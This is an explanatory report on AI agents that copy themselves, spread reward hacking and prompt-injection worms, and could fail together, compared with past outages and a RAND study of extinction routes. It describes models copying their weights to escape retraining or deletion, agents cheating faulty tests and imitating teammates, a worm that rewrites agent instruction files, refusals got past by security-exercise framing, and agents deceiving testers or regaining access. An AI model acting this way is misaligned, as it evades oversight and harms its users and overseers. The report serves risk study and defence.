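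Another common objection is that defenders would notice the files being transferred. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues agree that copying leaves signs, including large transfers and unusual GPU activity, but reply that their agents used several transfer methods and that large model files are routine traffic at organisations that work with AI. In some runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it, which looks like what thousands of legitimate users do every day.

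How easily a 119-gigabyte download would be noticed depends on where the machine is. It would stand out in a dentist's office, but a dentist's office rarely has a server that can run the model. Places with suitable GPUs are often places where such a download attracts no attention. An adaptive worm also needs to put the model on only a few machines and can send a much smaller program to the rest. Transfers between household devices would be easier to notice, because TV boxes in different homes do not normally exchange large files. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect those transfers, and Anthropic's researchers suggest that providers could then quarantine the affected customers.

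### Ability and inclination

In all three projects, people told the agents to spread. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out that Palisade tested the agents' ability to self-replicate, not their propensity to do so. The experiments are therefore more direct evidence about misuse than about rogue agents. A criminal can tell an agent to copy itself, and refusals are a weak barrier. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of runs against the first target but in none against the second, and Air and colleagues could often get past refusals by describing the task as a security exercise. Anyone with an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

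Other experiments tested what agents do without such an instruction. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang and colleagues gave agents control of a cluster of machines and put them under pressure, in one case by marking an agent's own deployment for deletion. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate. Starting another copy of a service is also the normal way to keep it running when a machine is about to be removed, so this behaviour could come from diligence as easily as from a wish to survive. It would produce extra copies in either case.

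Some results are harder to explain as a model diligently doing its assigned task. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights out of the company in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Because the experiment gave the model a strong reason to escape and an easy way to do it, these percentages are weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

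AI agents' ability to copy themselves has clearly grown faster than any sign that they are inclined to do so. Air and colleagues report that success on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, while AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Copying a model also would not have helped the agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass their test.

An agent with a different task might also find copies useful, for example if it ran short of computing power. Air and colleagues expect agents' incentive to copy themselves to grow as developers train them for longer tasks, because an agent that stays running and controls more resources is more likely to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that called for stronger safeguards, but by May 2026 it no longer triggered them at either company.

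## How misconduct can spread among widely deployed agents

Companies and their customers already start millions of agents, so agents can become numerous without copying themselves. These agents run with permission, on hardware that somebody pays for, and many can read their user's email or spend their user's money. If many of them misbehaved at once, they could be numerous enough to cause a disaster even if none escaped from the computers they were deployed on.

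### Personal agents in late 2026

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms in a browser and negotiate for its user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Six weeks later, CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts.

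The number of Muse accounts overstates how many agents are in regular use. Some weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that just over 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million people. He also said that Meta was building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). Users already trust the agent with their money. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand was so high that Zuckerberg had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits.

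OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Large organisations on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan get them by default, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Some actions require the user's approval. For example, a Dot that notices a price cut on a recently bought television can check the shop's policy, but it requests a refund only after the user approves.

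Each Dot has its own cloud computer and each Muse its own virtual machine. This separation helps keep one user's data away from another user's agent, but it does not make the agents decide differently. At launch, all Dots ran on a single model, GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

Widely deployed agents could misbehave together in three ways. Copies of one model may share a flaw, so that the same situation makes them all misbehave even if they have no contact with each other. Agents may see others misbehave and imitate them. Or someone may write a harmful instruction that each agent obeys and passes on. The last two require a channel between the agents, such as a shared folder or the message board that OpenAI's agents built in July.

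### A thousand failures a day, or ten million at once

Suppose 10 million agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. On average, 1,000 of them will fail each day. If the failures are independent, the daily total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. That is bad for about a thousand people, but the number is predictable, so a company can hire staff to deal with the failures.

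Now suppose that every failure has the same trigger, which occurs on one day in 10,000. Each agent's risk and the long-run average of 1,000 failures a day are unchanged. But the agents work without fault for an average of about 27 years, and then all 10 million fail on the same day. If only 80% encounter the trigger, eight million still fail.

Ordinary testing can make agents that share a failure trigger look safer than agents that fail independently. In a 30-day trial of 1,000 agents, a company would expect about three failures if the agents failed independently. If they shared a trigger, it would almost certainly see none, because the trigger would be unlikely to occur that month.

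Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. The trigger might be a faulty update, a particular date, or something that many agents read. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August essay by Will Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a very common website and an AI company's shared codebase as examples of surroundings that could make many agents misbehave at once. Anderson argues that people who look only for agents with a lasting hidden goal will miss this danger, since the agents may behave well until they meet the trigger.

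### Different models make many of the same mistakes

Researchers can measure how correlated agents' failures are, at least for honest mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which AI agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. The researchers compared which questions each agent got wrong. On a scale where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

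A standard formula converts a correlation *r* among *n* agents into the number of independent agents they are worth:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Ten copies of one model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents running different models are worth about 2.2. Even a million copies with a correlation of 0.68 would be worth only about 1.5. In the markets themselves, ten copies together did no better than one agent.

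Software written by different AI models can also share faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many versions had faults in common. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, competition to build the best model makes shared faults more likely, even between models from different companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines how insurers could cover AI agents, says three companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) already supply about 80% of the market.

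*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further and treats agents on a shared model as having a failure correlation near one, so a firm gets no credit for spreading its work across many of them. This is a sensible rule for setting reserves, but it assumes a higher correlation than the measured 0.68. A wrong forecast is also different from misconduct, and the nearest evidence about misconduct is that many of OpenAI's agents, when stuck on impossible tasks, looked for the same forbidden workaround.

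### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran the most thorough test of imitation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid registered each experiment's design and main predictions in advance.

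Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by forbidden means, for example with code that recognised the test's input and returned the answer it expected. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and AI readers then checked them without information about what the agent had seen.

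In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. The results below come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
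| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

The results for rejected cheats are the most troubling, because they suggest that catching misconduct may not contain it. The AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, yet a third of the agents that then saw the cheat used the same trick. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. But the cheat also shows a stuck agent a method that works, even when it is labeled "rejected".

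Agents sometimes cheated without an example to follow. When Vaid told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated with an empty record, compared with four of 68 without that sentence. The influence of teammates also appears smaller when agents already cheat often without an example. In an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, Luna cheated 44% of the time with none and 96% with one, a smaller increase than the one from 4% to 94%.

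Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. He planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network, and left out the labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Some agents probably cheated because they saw honest attempts fail, rather than because they were imitating a cheater. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record.

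Cheating did not reliably carry over to a second problem. When an agent had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. A fresh agent with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, hardly more than the 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

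Luna accounted for about 80% of the agents, and results differed greatly between models. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid also cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company can't rely on a model's brand for protection.

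Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, but in a case at Google DeepMind, an agent found one itself. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that worked on mathematical proofs. One of them discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

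### A worm made of text

Vaid's agents copied code that they happened to see. A prompt injection can spread more actively if it instructs the agent that reads it to send the same text to others. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built such an attack against OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April, and its agents can run commands on their owner's computer and join group chats with people and other agents.

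The worm first gets an agent to write the worm's text into a file of instructions that the agent reads every time it starts. From then on, the agent treats the text as its owner's orders. It carries out a harmful task at each start and passes the text on to other agents in its chats.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of delivering the text (a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace and a direct message) and three harmful tasks, such as collecting details of the computer or fetching further orders from the attacker. They ran every combination 50 times on each of five models, 2,250 trials in total, on an isolated network. A trial counted as a success only if the text survived a restart, the harmful task ran and the agent passed the worm on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax-M2.5. Add-ons were the most effective delivery method,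 with an 82% success rate.

An agent infected with the worm could try up to three times in conversation to infect each target, which raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. In longer tests, which stopped after five steps, the worm spread an average of 4.8 steps through add-ons but only 3.0 through direct messages. Each agent slightly reworded the direct messages, so a "coordinator directive" could gradually become a "peer suggestion" that the next agent ignored.

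People wrote AgentWorm, chose its harmful tasks and infected the first agent, so it is direct evidence about misuse. The agents that carried it were not rogue, because they mistook its text for a legitimate change to their settings. It is relevant to rogue agents because it shows how well harmful instructions can spread from one agent to another. During AISI's tests, Mythos 5 hid a prompt injection for AI coding assistants in a GitHub post, so agents can write such instructions without being asked. It is still unknown whether an agent would write self-spreading text for its own purposes.

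Goals can also spread by open persuasion. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes experiments in which one agent, starting from researchers' instructions, persuaded others to adopt an idea and pass it on. These agents also saved the idea in files, so it survived when their working memory was cleared. The idea did not spread to agents that were explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas, and Anderson takes the study as evidence that this risk is currently easy to reduce.

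### What could limit the spread

Narrow permissions worked best against AgentWorm. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that stops an agent from permanently changing its own instruction file. When it was on, the worm's success rate was zero. Written warnings in the agents' instructions only reduced the success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. Blocking dangerous commands stopped the harmful tasks, but the agents still carried the worm and passed it on.

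It is hard to get people to use such limits. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configurations that users had published on GitHub and found none with the sandbox on. Most of the files were templates or backups, so they are a poor sample of 40,000 installations, but inconvenience does discourage people from using limits. One owner complained that approving an agent's actions took 20 to 30 minutes a day and went back to an older version.

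Zha and Wang (2026) propose a stricter defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, which would stop an agent from doing anything risky after it has read text from an untrusted source. This blocked every attack they demonstrated. But a personal assistant reads strangers' emails and websites all day to act on them, so under this rule Muse or Dots would have to ask users for approval far more often.

Using varied models would help too, though less than the number of models suggests. If 10 million agents were split evenly among ten unrelated models, a flaw in one model would affect one million of them. But given the correlations measured so far, some of the other nine models would probably share the flaw. Since November, OpenAI has sent different Dots tasks to different models to save computing power, which adds some variety, but they are all OpenAI models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity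 Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that even a count of providers can overstate how varied a set of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. A worm can also spread despite variety in the surrounding software. Zha and Wang's worm passed through three different agent programs without being adapted to each one.

Honest agents can slow the copying of cheats by warning others early. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw one cheater, 12 did when a teammate had also posted a warning, and two did after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. He did not test whether deleting a cheat from the record would stop the copying. That seems the obvious next step, because many agents copied cheats that had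 been rejected.

### From laboratory cheating to serious harm

Fooling a faulty test harms nobody, and Vaid did not study whether agents would copy theft or sabotage as readily. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that some would, although Anderson notes that the agents involved may have been unusually easy to recruit because they were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

How often agents contact each other matters as much as how willing they are to misbehave. Zhang and colleagues predicted that AgentWorm would infect most OpenClaw agents, assuming each infected agent meets five others per round. At a 63% success rate, an infected agent causes an average of about three new infections per round with five contacts, more than one with two contacts, and fewer than one with a single contact. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, because real chats are busier and people may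 notice odd requests. Personal agents that mostly deal with shops and their own users may have few such contacts, whereas coding agents that share a company's files closely resemble Vaid's teams. For Muse and Dots, a shared flaw therefore seems more likely than spread between agents to make millions fail together.

Anderson also argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single ones, because an agent with a large goal needs helpers more. He concedes that the evidence is mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited hundreds of others, but their only goal was to pass their test.

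A shared flaw could be expensive even if the agents had no larger goal. People who shop through Muse commonly make purchases of more than $200, according to Сизов. If the flaw led 10 million agents to make one unwanted $200 purchase each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the $1 billion figure in California's law. If only the 2.5 million agents in daily use did so, the total would be $500 million. Banks and shops could reverse many of these payments, and nobody would die as a result of them. To cause deaths or cut off essential services, the agents would have to reach systems that people cannot go without for even a few days.

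## Past computer failures that disrupted whole societies

Computer failures have disrupted systems that society depends on several times without any involvement from AI. In 1988, a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that overloaded thousands of computers on the early internet by repeatedly reinfecting them. Four later failures did far more damage: the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, the WannaCry and NotPetya malware of 2017, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. These cases help in judging whether rogue agents would have a route to broad harm and how people would recover, though they are not evidence of what agents would want to do.

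### Two pieces of malware in 2017

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, locking their files and demanding a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) examines the attack's effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which was not a specific target.

WannaCry used a flaw in how Windows shares files within an organisation, so it could spread between computers without anyone opening an attachment. Microsoft had released a fix for current versions of Windows in March, and the NHS's technology body had sent two alerts asking hospitals to install it, but many had not. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a review of attacks on hospitals, blames the obsolete Windows XP, but the auditors heard that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which the fix would have protected.

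The first hospitals reported problems late in the morning. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm, but it took until 6:45 pm to settle who would lead the response, because nobody had rehearsed for a national cyberattack. Before locking a computer, the WannaCry malware tried to contact a certain web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. That evening, a security researcher activated this "kill switch" by registering the address, and the malware stopped locking devices.

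By then it had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. Staff could not open patient records or send scans to colleagues in other parts of the hospital. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and at least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent appointment cancelled. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Two were still doing so on 16 May, and NHS England closed the incident on 19 May. The NHS had not calculated the cost when the auditors reported, but *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* puts it at £92 million.

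NotPetya followed in June. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. The attackers first spread it through an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used, and it then moved through corporate networks into other countries. It looked like ransomware, but it destroyed data. A photograph in Reuters (2018) shows a Kyiv cashier writing a receipt by hand on 28 June, when many businesses had turned off their digital tills.

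The security company ESET estimated that Ukraine suffered 80% of the damage from NotPetya, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The rest was enough to close ports around the world. The shipping company Maersk said it spent as much as $300 million on new computers to replace the tens of thousands it had lost (Fortune, 2018). Other victims included the drugmaker Merck and the delivery company FedEx. The White House put the total damage at "billions of dollars" and, as CNN (2018) reported, called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Nobody found a central switch that would turn it off, so victims had to rebuild their networks.

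### A security update that crashed eight million computers

The CrowdStrike outage began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when the security company sent out a faulty update for Falcon, its program that watches for intruders. One part of Falcon had checked the update against a different set of inputs from the one another part received, and CrowdStrike had no test that would have caught the mismatch, according to SecurityWeek. As a result, Falcon tried to read memory outside its permitted range. In an ordinary program, such an error might close one window, but in Falcon it crashed the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which brought down the whole computer.

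CrowdStrike corrected the update after 78 minutes. By then, the update had sent more than eight million Windows systems into a restart loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The outage also affected large banks, US government systems, emergency services in several countries, and some factories and ports.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the outage's effect on American hospitals. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware attacks, so they could see which systems stopped responding. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 had disruptions. The researchers examined 1,098 failed services and judged that 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for fetal monitoring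 and for viewing scans. Most hospital services came back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

ECU Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, published a detailed timeline of its outage. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of the group's 14,500 devices crashed. Staff first reported crashes at 1:30 am local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike had corrected the update. Restarting fixed most of the devices, but technicians had to visit another 729, in many cases to delete the faulty file by hand. ECU Health recovered most devices within 24 hours. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations worldwide were back online by 29 July, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

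No official total exists for the cost. If repairs and lost work cost an assumed $500 per machine, the total for the eight million machines would be $4 billion.

### A crash in which every program did its job

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling over the Greek debt crisis when a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

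High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and sold them on, often to each other. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by staff of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, calls this a "hot potato" effect. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The reselling raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

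The fall spread from futures to shares because other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. SEC chairman Schapiro (2010) told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow Jones index dropped 573 points in five minutes and then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. About $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared, according to the SEC Historical Society. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices fell, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market when staff could not tell what was happening. Some shares then had no serious buyers left, and trades went through at a penny.

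At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the exchange in Chicago stopped the slide in futures by pausing trading in the contract for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could still place or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed none of them. Buyers returned, and by about 3 pm most prices were back to normal. The stock exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

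The fund's program was probably not the only cause. In 2016, the British trader Navinder Sarao admitted to manipulating the same futures market on several days, including the day of the crash (CFTC, 2016). But no program seems to have malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. The harm came from many programs reacting to one another, so testing each one separately would not have revealed it.

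### How a fault reaches services people depend on

| | What the affected systems shared | What access the cause had | Speed | Main services affected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | An unrepaired flaw in Windows | It could lock a computer's files | Hours | Hospitals | One week in the NHS |
| NotPetya | Windows networks and, in Ukraine, an accounting program | It could destroy a computer's data | About a day | Ports, shops, deliveries | Rebuilding of whole networks |
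| CrowdStrike | Falcon on Windows | It ran in the core of the operating system | 78 minutes | Hospitals, flights, banks | Hours to ten days |
| Flash crash | One market | It could place very large orders | Minutes | Share trading | About 20 minutes |

The three Windows failures could affect only computers that shared the same software. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* states that its outage did not affect computers running Linux or macOS. But sharing software also made repair easier, because one fix worked for everyone.

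Installing updates promptly protects computers from attack but can expose them to faulty updates. Hospitals that promptly installed Microsoft's update were safe from WannaCry. The computers that crashed in 2024 were those that were switched on and received the newest update at once. Sending updates to a small group first would limit the damage from a faulty one but leave everybody else open to attack for longer.

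In every case except the flash crash, people learned of the failure after most of the damage was done. Trading recovered fastest because the exchange had an automatic pause. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide halts on share trading, and the SEC later worked with the exchanges to add pauses for individual stocks. Hospital computers had no similar automatic safeguard. At ECU Health, two hours passed between the first reports and the call to the executive in charge.

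The number of infected machines is a poor guide to the harm. WannaCry locked devices at only 34 of the 80 disrupted trusts. The other 46 reported no infection, but they had shut down their own systems as a precaution, disconnected from the NHS network, or shared records with a trust that was offline. The auditors counted infections in just 1% of diagnostic equipment, such as MRI scanners, and the national databases were never infected. At ECU Health, the patient records system kept running, but staff could not open it from a crashed computer. An attacker or a fault can therefore cut people off from an essential service without infecting or crashing the system that provides it.

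A route to broad harm is easier to find than it might appear. WannaCry's makers and the CrowdStrike engineers disrupted hospitals without having to understand them, because the hospitals already depended on the computers that failed.

### Why the damage did not last

NotPetya caused more than $1 billion in damage, the threshold in California's law, so a digital failure without AI has already reached the lower edge of a societal-level disaster. None of the four cases came close to a months-long collapse of a country's essential services.

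The main reason is that the failures damaged data and software but left buildings, equipment and skilled people in place. A hospital whose computers fail still has its operating theatres and surgeons. Organisations could restore data from copies and replace PCs, and the stock exchange could cancel certain trades. If a blackout destroyed large transformers, or malware made a chemical plant explode, restoring data would not repair the physical damage.

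The causes of these failures also did not adapt to people's attempts to fix them. CrowdStrike's faulty file did not change while technicians deleted it from one machine after another. WannaCry kept checking the same web address after the researcher had registered it. Once people had found a fix for each problem, they could reuse it as often as necessary.

Luck also limited the damage. WannaCry struck on a Friday, shortly before family doctors' practices closed for the weekend, and the researcher found the kill switch the same day. CrowdStrike's update reached North Carolina just after midnight, when ECU Health was using only some of the servers that deliver its patient records. Dennis and colleagues think this timing was a significant reason the records stayed available.

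These failures may also have harmed more people than the official accounts suggest. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients from WannaCry, but nobody counted the diverted ambulances or the cancelled appointments with family doctors. Tully and colleagues found no authority in the United States that can track such hospital outages as they happen. A few dozen extra deaths across several hundred hospitals would be very hard to detect, so the lack of reported deaths is weak evidence that there were none.

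### If the cause could adapt to repairs

Nothing that can adapt its behavior has yet caused a failure this large, so any comparison with rogue agents is an inference from the four cases and the experiments with adaptive worms.

The largest difference would be that a repair might not stay repaired. Suppose that a share *p* of repaired machines fails again after each repair. On average, each machine then needs:

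**repairs per machine = 1 / (1 − p)**

If half of the machines failed again after each repair, ECU Health's 729 visits would become about 1,460. If nine in ten did, they would become 7,290, and a one-day repair job might take more than a week. Technicians could lower *p* by finding out how the agents were getting back in, but the agents might meanwhile be looking for another way. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a small scale when they used leftover keys to regain control of a server.

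A kill switch like WannaCry's would also be less dependable against AI agents. If some agents were still running, they could notice that their copies had stopped and remove the check that stopped them. Switching off a model on its developer's servers would still work just as well, because changing their code would not let agents run without computing power.

Agents could interfere with the recovery. During WannaCry, hospital staff replaced their email with WhatsApp messages on personal phones. During the CrowdStrike outage, ECU Health warned its employees about scammers who might pose as IT technicians. An agent that deceives people as readily as Mythos 5 did in the British tests could also pose as a technician and persuade a nurse to reconnect an infected computer.

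Other differences would favour the defenders. The experimental worm that devised its own attacks needed days to reach half of a small network, whereas the CrowdStrike update did all its damage in little more than an hour. Agents would also need a reason to cause an outage. NotPetya's makers wanted to hurt Ukraine, but an agent trying to pass a test or finish a task usually benefits from working computers. Such agents would be more likely to cause widespread harm as a side effect, as in the flash crash, or because people disconnected their systems to remove the agents.

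Much of what worked in past failures could also work against a more complex cause, such as an AI agent. However capable an agent is, it cannot alter a paper chart, a backup on a disk in a locked cupboard, or a computer that a technician has disconnected from the network and is reinstalling from a clean copy. A hospital can also disconnect its own network without anyone else's agreement, which is a far smaller step than shutting down the internet. It would be harder to know which backups to trust. If intruders had been in the network for weeks, recent backups might contain whatever they had left behind, and the hospital would have to restore an older one and lose the data recorded since.

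Disconnecting computers and working on paper also does more harm the longer it lasts. In the flash crash, some firms went back to trading by hand and could handle only a few securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Hospitals manage better and can work this way for weeks. Dennis and colleagues cite an average of more than 24 days of emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack, at a cost of about $10 million. But those hospitals had suppliers, laboratories and neighbours whose computers still worked. The five English hospitals that turned away emergency patients in May 2017 could do so safely only because nearby hospitals could take them.

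## RAND's study of what AI would need to cause human extinction

Societies recovered from past computer failures because their buildings, equipment and skilled people survived. Human extinction is the opposite extreme. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examines whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The study lists what such an AI would need, much of which is unnecessary for a smaller disaster.

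### A hypothesis meant to be disproved

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would refute this. They looked for one involving nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, which people already regard as existential threats. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the study wargaming, but Vermeer describes it as an analysis.

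Vermeer's team deliberately chose a method that produces no probability. They doubted that forecasts of AI-caused extinction, which often range from 0 to 10% by 2100, are much use to policymakers. The forecasts have not converged since. In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of "doom" as high as 99.99% and notes that some people use the word for extinction and others for a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI whose own figure is 10–20%, calls such numbers wild guesses.

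RAND's question is easier to argue about, because other people can check how many warheads exist or how many survivors a plague would leave. But "conclusively" is a high bar for any scenario to meet, and studying three areas can't rule out danger in a fourth.

### Nuclear war

RAND considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a part in its launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain unauthorised control of the systems involved. RAND found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction.

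The main obstacle to causing extinction by nuclear war is that the world has too few warheads, and a cleverer AI would not change that. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000, which is not enough to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects such a war to be cataclysmic but thinks some people would probably survive.

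The "probably" matters because other experts are less confident. In October 2026, a commission of 35 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* compared 17 threats to health. It put only malicious use of AI and famine caused by nuclear conflict in its category of possible extinction by 2100, and it considered both unlikely, according to 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026).

### Engineered pathogens

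RAND could not determine whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk, but could not rule out the possibility that they are. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. His team judged that a determined attacker might overcome this obstacle, but would also have to find and kill the communities that would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening.

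An AI would also need human helpers, or robots that can do many kinds of work, to carry out the physical work at every stage. Unless it had first found a replacement for human labour, the power stations and data centres it runs on would almost certainly shut down as people died, probably before it had killed everyone. A human group with the same aim would not have this last problem.

### Deliberate heating of the planet

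RAND concluded that AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and some last for hundreds or thousands of years. An amount weighing less than the plastic people make in a year would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis.

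RAND added that AI's part in such a scheme was unclear. AI's role is less obvious here than in the other routes RAND studied, although the physics is firmer. The obstacles are mostly organisational. Factories would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale while the AI hid the work, its purpose and its effects on the atmosphere from international monitors. If people discovered the scheme early, they could close the factories.

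Judging each route separately may understate the danger. RAND acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several routes, so that no single one had to kill everyone, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. RAND concluded that extinction by these routes is not plausible unless someone or something intends it, and that even then the attacker would face severe constraints.

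### Four requirements and six conditions

RAND identified four things an AI would need for any of the three routes. Vermeer writes that an AI would fail unless it had all four, but that someone might build one that did, "perhaps even unintentionally".

| What RAND says extinction requires | Nearest of the six conditions | What a smaller disaster requires |
|---|---|---|
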